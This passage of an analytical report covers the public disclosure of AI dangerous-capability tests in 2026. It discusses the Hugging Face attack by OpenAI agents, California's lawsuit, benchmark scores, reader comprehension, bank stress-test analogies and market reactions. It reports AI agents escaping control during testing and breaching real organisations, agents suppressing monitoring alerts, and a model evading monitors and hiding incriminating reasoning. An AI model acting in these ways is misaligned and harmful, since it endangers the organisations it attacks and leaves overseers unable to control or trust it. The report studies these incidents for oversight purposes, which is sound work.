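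Strong elicitation also makes a test more dangerous. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as an informative test requires. Some of the greatest danger from a model may therefore arise during testing, before there is anything to publish.

Lawmakers can easily overlook incidents that begin in testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the attack, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July. Its sponsors cited the incident, but the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. The bill would require reports on only a short list of serious events, and only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so the bill would apparently not have required OpenAI to report it.

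Other companies had this problem too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models was internal, so it too would have had no release report. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers.

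In another OpenAI case, the people affected took longer to find out. In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California's later complaint against the company. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about access to a Medicare portal until September. Hugging Face could announce its own breach because it had detected the intrusion. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to find and report it.

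### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

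The figure of 80 cases is alarming but hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a blocked website to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Readers would also need to know how many agents OpenAI had run. It launched tens of thousands for the July tests alone, so 80 cases might be a tiny share of all runs. They might also be only the cases that OpenAI noticed.

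Bonta's office suspects the latter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the office said that the known attacks may be "just the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about them. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community. Both claims can cover what a company does before it releases a model, and both make its public assurances important evidence. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the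 allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The court orders and surrendered profits could cost OpenAI far more than these penalties.

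OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't show its own precautions were adequate. The two sides also contradict each other on whether OpenAI cooperated. A court could settle that by comparing what the state asked for with what OpenAI supplied. When California filed the suit, no court had ruled on any of these allegations.

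The lawsuit may affect what developers publish about future incidents. California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A company's lawyers might conclude that a vaguer report would have been safer. But California also cites OpenAI's "lack of transparency" as one reason nobody knows the true extent of the problem, so saying less would also be risky. How much developers disclose will depend on whether courts and officials treat companies that report their failures more leniently than those that hide them.

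### What bank stress tests suggest

Bank regulators have long debated how much bad news to publish in a crisis. In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would survive with the capital it has, meaning the owners' money that absorbs losses. In May 2009, the US Federal Reserve published such estimates for 19 of the largest American banking groups, with each bank's losses broken down by type of loan. It estimated that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years, and it told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. The US Treasury had promised to provide capital to any of the 19 that could not raise enough privately.

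European supervisors published their own test in July 2010. Only seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The supervisors assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep until maturity. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

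The American test calmed markets and the European one did not, and their designs may be part of the reason. A supervisor that tells more than half of the banks to raise money is more believable when it passes the rest. But some European governments were also close to running out of money, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of what supervisors published.

Publishing everything is not always best for banks. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) show why in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, which models banks that protect themselves by selling risky assets for cash. Suppose four banks each need $100 million, and their assets are worth $130, $110, $90 and $70 million. If buyers don't know which bank is which, they will pay the average, $100 million, and all four banks survive. If the supervisor publishes every value, the two weaker banks cannot raise enough. Now suppose a crisis cuts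 each value by $10 million. The average falls to $90 million, so no bank can raise enough if the supervisor publishes nothing. If the supervisor announces only that the weakest bank has failed its stress test, the other three can still survive, because their assets are worth $100 million on average.

| Banks that can raise $100 million | Publish nothing | Announce only that the weakest bank failed | Publish every value |
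|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times ($130, $110, $90 and $70 million) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Crisis ($120, $100, $80 and $60 million) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The example assumes that the strongest banks will sell at the average price, but they may refuse if they know they are worth more. More generally, a supervisor may need to publish more in a crisis than in normal times, though not necessarily everything.

In *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) examined whether the published results gave investors any new information. They measured the size of share price movements, regardless of direction. If one bank's shares rise 3% on good results and another's fall 3% on bad ones, the average change is zero even though investors learned something about both. They found unusually large price movements and heavier trading around the disclosures, with stronger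 effects for riskier and more indebted banks. They also found no evidence that the tests had led private analysts to produce less information.

Banks' own accounts were less reliable. Huizinga and Laeven (2012), in *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, found that American banks overstated the value of their distressed property-related assets during the mortgage crisis. Banks with many mortgage-backed securities set aside less money for bad loans. Investors most needed accurate accounts from distressed banks, but those banks used their freedom in classifying these securities to make their books look better.

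An AI developer's evaluation report is more like a bank's own accounts than a stress test. In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve applied one scenario to every bank and had access to confidential data. No American regulator runs a comparable test on AI models, and METR's investigators worked within limits that OpenAI set. The favourable evidence on stress tests therefore supports testing by a regulator more than it supports developers' own reports.

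The argument for keeping some results secret also applies less well to AI. Revealing that a bank is weak can make it collapse, because depositors and lenders withdraw their money. A report that a model is dangerous adds to the danger only if it gives attackers a method or reveals an unfixed software flaw. OpenAI had a good reason to tell JFrog about the flaws in its software before describing them publicly, but that reason no longer applies once users have had time to install the fix.

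## What do different readers take from the same report?

A security specialist who spends a day reading OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra can work out roughly which attacks the model can carry out. Someone who reads in a newspaper that Astra got a perfect score on a hacking test learns much less and may be misled. No published experiment appears to have tested how well readers understand reports on dangerous capabilities. An experiment on a similar kind of document suggests that a short, clear summary helps experts at least as much as laypeople, though it didn't test whether the summary made their conclusions more accurate.

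### What each reader needs to know

| Reader | Needs to find out | Can check | Mostly has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the hazard, such as a virologist | Whether success in the test would help a real attacker | Whether the tasks resemble real work in the field | That the evaluators got the model's best performance |
| AI evaluator | Whether the test could have missed an ability | Budget, attempts and scoring, if the developer publishes them | That the tasks matter outside the test |
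| Official | Whether the developer or the state has to act | Whether the report matches the law and the developer's own framework | The technical judgement behind the verdict |
| Investor | Whether the model will bring sales, delays or lawsuits | Whether the report fits the company's other statements | Nearly all the technical content |
| Journalist | What is new and why it matters | Earlier reports and the opinions of outside experts | Those experts' judgement |
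| Member of the public | Whether to use the model or worry about it | Whether different news sources agree | Journalists and officials |

A virologist and an AI evaluator can each miss something that the other would notice. One of Astra's tests has 60 questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. The experts' consensus answers were right 80% of the time, which OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. A virologist could judge whether the questions were hard enough, while an evaluator would know to ask about refusals. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher one, so Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests instead of two.

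Officials and technical readers also say they want different things. Between February and April 2026, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with AI evaluations in technical or policy roles. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could repeat a test, while all the policy interviewees wanted to know who had reported a score. The policy interviewees also stressed that policymakers have little time to piece together technical details and need clear takeaways.

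### Noticing, extracting and interpreting

*Disclosure processing costs, investors' information choice, and equity market outcomes* (Blankespoor, deHaan and Marinovic, 2020) reviews research on how the effort of reading company reports affects investors. A reader has to notice that the information exists, extract it from the document and work out what it implies. Each step takes time or money, so even a sensible reader will skip some of it, though many studies of financial markets assume that investors know whatever a company has published. Blankespoor and colleagues find that this affects large investors as well as small ones, and that professionals have less attention to give any one company on days when many others announce their earnings. AI evaluators presumably have the same problem when developers release models close together, as in September 2026, when Anthropic's card for Mythos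 5.1 and OpenAI's card for Astra both came out.

Even when a document is public, it can matter whether readers notice it. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to make some American companies' filings available only on paper, in its reading room. When it closed the room in April 2020 because of COVID-19, it began posting scans of some filings online, and share prices then reacted markedly to their content. AI reports are online from the start, but they change. On 9 September, six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Anyone who read the card on the day of release would have to return to the change log to learn of this.

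Information is easier to extract from a document written for software as well as people. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) studied a rule that made American companies tag the figures in their footnotes so that computers could read them. Companies responded by putting more figures in their footnotes than similar companies not yet subject to the rule. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries could have a similar effect on AI reports, although AI developers have no equivalent of accounting standards that specify which figures to include.

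Interpreting a disclosure can also be hard work, as it was in the bond market. Dealers who sell bonds to investors add a markup to the price, which investors could once estimate from published transaction prices, but only with some effort. *From Implicit to Explicit* (Cuny, Even-Tov and Watts, 2021) finds that disclosing markups explicitly affected their size, even though investors could already estimate them. Similarly, readers of an AI report could look up how human experts did on a virology exam, but most would not. A developer can save them the search by printing the human score beside the model's.

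### How 100% and 42% describe the same model

OpenAI tested Astra on two public benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The system card gives the ExploitBench score in its text but shows the ExploitGym score only in a chart. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both exact numbers, with the 100% in its opening paragraph and the 42.4% much further down.

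| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploit 20 recent flaws in V8 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 software components similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 45.5% | 4.5% |
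| FrontierCyber, run by the security company Irregular | Complete 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 38.1% | 15.0% |

Several differences between the two public benchmarks could explain the gap. ExploitBench gives the model five attempts at each flaw, awards full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choice, and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, and a separate AI judge rejects any attack that uses a different flaw from the intended one. This rule matters because Astra may have seen some old flaws in training. In one ExploitBench task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another from 2024 and broke in through that, an attack ExploitGym would have rejected.

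Someone who reads only headlines might have seen in Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, that Astra "aced ExploitBench with a 100% score", and could easily infer that the model can break into almost anything. They would think differently if they knew that the flaws were already public, that the model received a description of each flaw along with its fix, and that OpenAI itself thought the score might be inflated. It would also help to know that Astra scored 39% on recent flaws, though some of those may be impossible to exploit fully. A headline about the 42.4% could make the model seem less dangerous than it is, because that figure corresponds to about 368 working attacks and a criminal needs only one that works on the right target.

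An official deciding whether people need protection from the model needs more than the two percentages. In the card's summary, OpenAI explains the "Critical" rating by saying that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems. The detailed section on OpenAI's expert-led tests describes working attacks on a browser and an operating system. The official could infer that the danger is real but its breadth is uncertain, and could ask how many other targets OpenAI tried. They would also need to know how well the safeguards hold, because OpenAI ran its tests without them and the public version refuses to write working attacks. If outsiders could easily get around those refusals, the official would have a much stronger reason to act.

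A security specialist can learn more from the details. In the browser test, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The experts then asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI did not let the experts give Astra any technical ideas, but a specialist might still wonder whether it would have spotted the missing protections by itself.

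The specialist would also want to break down the ExploitGym score, because 181 of the 869 challenges involve V8. If Astra solved all of those, as its perfect ExploitBench score might suggest, it solved only about 187 of the other 688, or 27%. That would make it outstanding at attacking browsers but much less reliable against other software. If it instead reached the same overall score by doing equally well on every kind of software, the specialist should worry about a wider range of targets.

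### What experiments have found

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing AI evaluation reports. The researchers designed a one-page card that sets out an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data in plain words, and compared it with a longer conventional report covering the same content. The 235 participants, all living in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people who roughly matched the US population in age, sex and race.

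Each participant read a card about one hypothetical supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After each document, the participant wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers then rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

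| Group | Average email rating with the report | Average email rating with the card | Difference in standard deviations | Average time with the report | Average time with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1.3 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.2 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 0.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

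These effects were large enough that, on average, members of the public with the card wrote better emails than compliance experts with the full report. The experts gained slightly more from the card than the public did, so a clear summary helps even people who could in principle manage without one. Participants' own ratings of their expertise did not predict the quality of their emails.

But the experiment didn't measure whether participants understood the systems correctly. The raters gave credit for discussing risks and safeguards, which the card lays out under clear headings, so a participant could have scored well by repeating them. Supermarket cameras are also much easier to picture than an attack on a JavaScript engine. Some participants sensed that the card left things out, and one developer thought "there may be something missing in the big picture". A card for a dangerous-capability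 report might leave out the token budget. Bogucka and colleagues do not regard cards as a replacement for detailed reports.

They also describe an earlier study in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. Readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A developer might therefore publish a long report to make its AI seem more trustworthy, even if fewer people can understand it.

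Other evidence on model cards is weaker. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), every participant doubted that an analyst without machine learning expertise would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it, and most (six) complained about jargon. But the study had fewer than twelve participants, they were giving opinions about what other people would understand, and the questions were about ordinary models. Reuel and colleagues received favourable comments on their evaluation cards in interviews, including one about how much time the cards save. They plan systematic usability testing but have not yet reported any.

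In the experiments behind *Business Acquisition Disclosures*, investors judged announcements that one company was buying another. When an announcement explained poorly how the buyer would benefit, a separate list of the intangible assets it was acquiring could compensate. A list of test conditions might likewise help readers of an AI report when the developer explains its verdict badly, but only if they know what the conditions imply. In Jin, Luca and Martin's game, complex reports misled readers even though they were truthful.

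### A rating or the evidence behind it

Some researchers want AI developers to publish something like the nutrition labels on food. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that users, parents, doctors and policymakers are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers, and proposes a plain summary with links to the underlying evidence. But a danger rating depends much more on who gives it than the sugar figure on a food label does, because laboratories can't measure how dangerous an AI model is the way they can measure sugar.

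A layperson can still learn more from a rating than from a test score. Someone who knows only that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" has a better idea of the danger than someone who knows only the 100% or the 42.4% score, because OpenAI's experts considered all the tests together. The rating is also believable because it is inconvenient for OpenAI.

Reassuring ratings are more of a problem, because "below threshold" alone doesn't show how strong the test was. In the first section's example, the strength of the test made the difference between a 2.7% and a 12.2% chance of danger. Adding a second rating, for the strength of the test, would restore most of the lost information with one more word. But the developer would have an obvious reason to overrate its own test, so someone else would have to assign that rating.

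The ungraded evaluation cards from Reuel and colleagues present the same data in two ways. Technical readers get a list of missing settings, while other readers get sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is less misleading than a grade, which implies that the gaps can be added up. But it leaves a busy official to decide how serious each gap is, which the official may not be able to do. An independent rating that links to the evidence would probably serve more people than a rating or the evidence alone. Nobody seems to have compared these options among readers of dangerous-capability reports.

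### Can specialists and journalists read for everyone else?

Most people will never open a system card, so they depend on others to read it for them. This often works in financial markets. Blankespoor and colleagues find compelling evidence that journalists and data providers can make company reports easier to use, though there is less research so far on social media.

Coverage of the Astra card somewhat supports the idea. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) passed on the warning that a model may have seen public benchmarks in training, and described the newer test built to address this. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) instead highlighted the card's findings that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade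 OpenAI's monitors when told to. Someone who read both articles would understand the main risks fairly well, unlike someone who saw only the perfect ExploitBench score.

Journalists can only pass on what a report contains or what a specialist tells them, and few specialists have a financial reason to study these reports closely. An investor who finds something important in a company's accounts can profit by trading on it before others notice, but a virologist who finds a weak test in a system card will probably publish the finding for free. Suppose a proper review costs $5,000 in working time and is worth $1 to each of 100,000 readers. The review would be worth far more than it costs, but no single reader would pay for it. This may be one reason that one watchdog, the Midas Project, made most of the complaints about developers' compliance with their safety frameworks.

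Specialists also disagree, and non-experts can rarely tell who is right. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened software, but according to the card, Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the hardest category, "Elite". A layperson might conclude that one of the two was exaggerating.

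Both findings can be true. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself with web access, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The two organizations also chose different targets and may define "hardened" differently. Neither disputes that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in real software. A journalist could help readers most by explaining that the experts agree on this and disagree about how strong a target's defenses can be before the model fails. Readers who don't get that explanation should become less certain about the model instead of choosing the more convenient expert.

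Readers rarely see such disagreements. In their collection of mostly ordinary performance tests, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. For example, GPT-5's score on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three sources. Different test settings could produce such gaps without anyone being dishonest, so a second opinion is most useful when both parties publish their settings.

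AI summaries make it easier to read further, and many people will find them more convenient than any journalist's account. They can also omit important information. A program that reads only the text of the Astra card will find the 100% on ExploitBench but not the ExploitGym score, which is in a chart. Checking a summary for errors would not reveal the omission. The software that Reuel and colleagues use to write benchmark descriptions likewise checks them for factual accuracy but not completeness. Even METR's investigators were slow to notice their AI analysts' errors.

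AI summaries could also lead more readers to make the same mistakes. Three journalists who read the Astra card picked out different facts, so a reader could compare their articles and notice what one had missed. If most people ask the same few models for a summary, they may all miss the same caveat. Some will ask a developer's own model to summarise that developer's report. A cautious reader could ask specific questions, such as whether the tests ran without safeguards and how many attempts the tested model got, and then check the answers against the card. But to do this, readers need to know something about what a good report should contain, and those who depend most on summaries are least likely to know it.

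## How do markets and governments react to the reports?

Investors and officials react to news about dangerous AI models within days, but they rarely seem to react to published test results alone. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply after Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but too much else happened that week to isolate the report's effect. In June the US government restricted two other models, and both times officials had private evidence about what the models could do.

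### Measuring a share-price reaction

Economists use an event study to estimate how a piece of news affected a share price. A share may fall only because the whole market fell, so they first predict how it would have moved without the news and then subtract the prediction:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

The prediction depends on the share's beta, which measures how strongly it usually moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If the market falls 1% on the day of a report and the share falls 6%, then

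abnormal return = −6% − (1.2 × −1%) = −4.8%

Part of this may be chance. If the share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, a move of at least 4.8 points in either direction would happen on about one in 18 ordinary days. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many events. Averaging over many companies on the same day helps less, because share prices in one industry tend to rise and fall together.

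Averaging also can't separate news that arrives together. Suppose a developer launches a model, claims that it has remarkable abilities and publishes a risk report on the same day. The researcher has one abnormal return and three possible causes. The −4.8% could be −3% for the launch, −1.8% for the claim and nothing for the report. It could equally be −7% for the launch and the claim together and +2.2% for a report that investors found reassuring. To tell which is right, the researcher would need days on which only one of the three happened.

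### Cybersecurity shares after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April. It withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. On Thursday 9 April, shares in Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne fell between 4.9% and 6.5%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026). Over three trading sessions that week, Palo Alto Networks lost about 12% and CrowdStrike about 11%, according to Zonebourse's *Claude Mythos d'Anthropic fait plonger les acteurs de la cybersécurité* (2026). Both companies had early access to the model through Glasswing. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* points out that working with Anthropic did not protect such companies from the sell-off.

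A researcher has to choose a benchmark to turn these falls into abnormal returns. The S&P 500's software index fell 2.6% on the Thursday. If a security company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as that index, the four companies' abnormal returns were between −1.8% and −3.4%. But investors were also selling other software shares partly because of Mythos, so this benchmark removes some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A broader index would leave that effect in, along with the effects of all other worries about software companies.

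Investors had many other worries. Reuters mentions a seemingly fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and concern about private loans to technology companies. Zscaler, another security company, fell 8.8% after a brokerage downgraded it. *Software stocks selloff* (2026) adds a new model from Meta, new Anthropic tools for building agents, and the investor Michael Burry's remark that Anthropic was taking business from the software company Palantir. In Stocktwits' *NOW, SNOW, ZS, INTU Stocks Plummet*, analysts blame Anthropic's announcement that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion. Software shares had also been falling for months. A large software fund lost 3.9% that day and was down more than 27% for the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026).

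Some of the news about Mythos came out before 7 April. On 27 March, after a leak about the model and a new Anthropic security tool, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks fell by around 6% on average during the session, according to XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026). RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026) reports a fall of about 3% in a wider cybersecurity fund. An event study that started on 7 April would miss this part of the reaction, but starting it in March would add two weeks of unrelated news.

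Over a longer period, most of the losses in cybersecurity stocks seem to have come before the April report. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracks a basket of 13 large cybersecurity companies. The basket was already down 19.8% for the year at the end of March. At its lowest point in April it was down 25.6%, a further fall of about 7% from its end-of-March level.

The same shares had also fallen after Anthropic introduced a feature in Claude on 20 February that scans software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. CrowdStrike fell 8% and a cybersecurity fund 4.9%, according to The Business Times' *Cyber stocks slide as Anthropic unveils Claude security tool*. Investors worried that AI companies would compete with security companies. That worry could have caused much of the April fall even if Anthropic had published no risk report.

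The system card reached some investors, though perhaps not the part about danger. *Software stocks selloff* cites the card for Mythos Preview's gains of 17 and 13 percentage points on two tests of ordinary software work. It also quotes a stock analyst who expected the model to disrupt information-technology services but cautioned that its abilities were largely unproven in practice, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A market strategist told Reuters that if Mythos really was exposing old vulnerabilities, existing software was weak. He was responding to the hacking claim, but he treated it as bad news for software companies and didn't discuss what criminals might do with such a model.

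### From bad news to good news

Investors later reversed their view of what dangerous AI meant for security companies. By 2 November, Privette's basket was up 64.4% for the year, against 10.0% for the S&P 500. He thinks investors were wrong in April, since companies still need help fixing a flaw after it is found. His basket is weak evidence for a general claim because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 of the 64.4 points. He also warns that the timing of AI announcements doesn't prove that they caused anything.

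The change is still visible in how the shares responded to similar news:

| Date in 2026 | News about AI | Share prices | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Anthropic launches a security feature | CrowdStrike −8%, Okta −9.2% | Continuing fear of AI competition |
| 27 March | A leak reveals Mythos | Leading security companies about −6% | A new Anthropic security tool |
| 9 April | Investors absorb the report on Mythos Preview | Four security companies −4.9% to −6.5% | Fragile ceasefire, Meta's new model, Burry's remarks |
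| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety | Palo Alto Networks +4.6%, CrowdStrike +2.8% | Nvidia launches an agent-safety platform with both companies |

The September figures come from Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains* (2026), which attributes the rise to both the Nvidia platform and the run of AI incidents. Security companies' shares fell in April amid news of a model with dangerous hacking skills, but rose in September amid news of a model that could evade human oversight. The shares apparently respond to whether investors expect AI to replace security companies or bring them customers, so even a perfectly measured reaction would not show how dangerous investors think a model is.

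OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra are slightly better suited to an event study, because the company spread the news over a month. Its early August statement that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities did not coincide with the model's launch. On 10 August, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks reached record highs, which Insider Monkey's *CrowdStrike Holdings (CRWD) & Palo Alto Networks (PANW)* (2026) attributes to a conference about the dangers of AI. The source is weak, but the conference alone is enough to make it hard to isolate the effect of the August statement. In September, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating only two days before it published the system card and began the release, so a three-day window would include all three events. Nobody appears to have published an event study of either statement.

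OpenAI's share price could not change on any of these dates because its shares were not publicly traded, and neither were Anthropic's in April. A November headline on XTB's site refers to gains in Anthropic's shares since it went public, so future studies may be able to measure what investors think a report means for the company that wrote it.

### What formal studies have measured

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the stock returns of companies with high and low exposure to AI around 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. From the day before a release to the day after, the high-exposure stocks returned 1.09 percentage points more on average, after adjusting for the market. Around 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was only 0.29 points.

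Investors therefore seem to learn something when a leading developer releases a model, and they mostly treat the release as good news for the AI industry. The researchers did not separate the releases by how alarming their reports were, and some of the 29 had no detailed risk report, so the result measures the combined effect of the releases and any reports that came with them.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at three announcements Anthropic made between January and March 2026, before Mythos Preview. The clearest reaction came around 24 February, when share prices fell most among companies whose revenue AI directly threatened. Trading volume roughly doubled both among companies that sell technology services and in the comparison group, so something other than Anthropic's news may have been moving the market. A report on AI and jobs on 5 March had almost no average effect on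 the technology service companies' shares. The paper presents its results as an exploratory illustration.

A better design would use days when only the report changed, such as when OpenAI or Anthropic corrects a system card. If investors read the reports closely, a correction that made a model look much more dangerous should move prices, with no product launch that could also explain the change. Most corrections so far have been too small to test this. The favourable evidence from bank stress tests had a similar advantage, since the Federal Reserve published results without launching a product.

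### Customers, insurers and private investors

Customers with access to Mythos Preview reacted more to the model than to the report. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied how many software vulnerabilities Glasswing companies disclosed before and after getting access. He compared them with Chinese and Russian companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to that group and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Their disclosures had already nearly doubled in March, while launch partners were testing the model and before Anthropic announced it.

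Mosk's results are also an outside check on Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at finding flaws. Attackers did not benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of the Glasswing companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. However, Anthropic chose which companies got access, and Mosk could count only disclosed flaws. His results concern defenders using the model under agreed conditions, so they don't show how much damage criminals could do with it.

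Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview to independent researchers, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to software companies, but their reporting changed too. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers may have expected more competition after reading the announcement, or found fewer flaws left to discover.

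Companies' demand for protection also seems to have grown. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026), Mythos had lifted demand for security software, but CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% in June because its forecasts disappointed investors. A share price reflects whether news is better or worse than investors expected, so a report can bring a company more customers and still precede a fall in its shares.

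Insurers' reactions would be especially useful evidence, because a company that insures against cyberattacks loses money if it underestimates a model's danger. A rise in premiums after an alarming report, or a new exclusion for attacks by AI agents, would be better evidence of danger than CrowdStrike's share price. No published study appears to have looked for either. Private investors' reactions are also hard to observe, because these investors negotiate prices confidentially and can ask a developer for information that the public never sees. One of Anthropic's largest investors reacted strongly to a safety finding in 2026, but the investor had made that finding itself.

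### The official reaction to Mythos Preview

Officials responded to Mythos Preview within days. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Mosk quotes the head of the Bank of England, who thought the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The Bank also said it was testing the risks of AI to the financial system.

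Anthropic's public announcement probably prompted the American warning, given how quickly it followed. It is unclear whether Powell and Bessent had also seen private evidence. British officials had their own evidence from AISI's tests of the model. Besides the simulated network attack, AISI tested Mythos Preview on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier, and it solved 73% of them.

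In Brussels, the announcement led to questions about whether the European Union had enough experts to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, pointed out that from August the AI Office would be able to demand information and, where necessary, access to models.

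These reactions are the best evidence that a public warning can matter to governments. Central bankers can't prepare banks for a model they don't know about. Officials first responded with warnings, questions and more testing, which they could justify without knowing exactly how dangerous the model was. Anthropic had already imposed the main restriction itself by limiting access to the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

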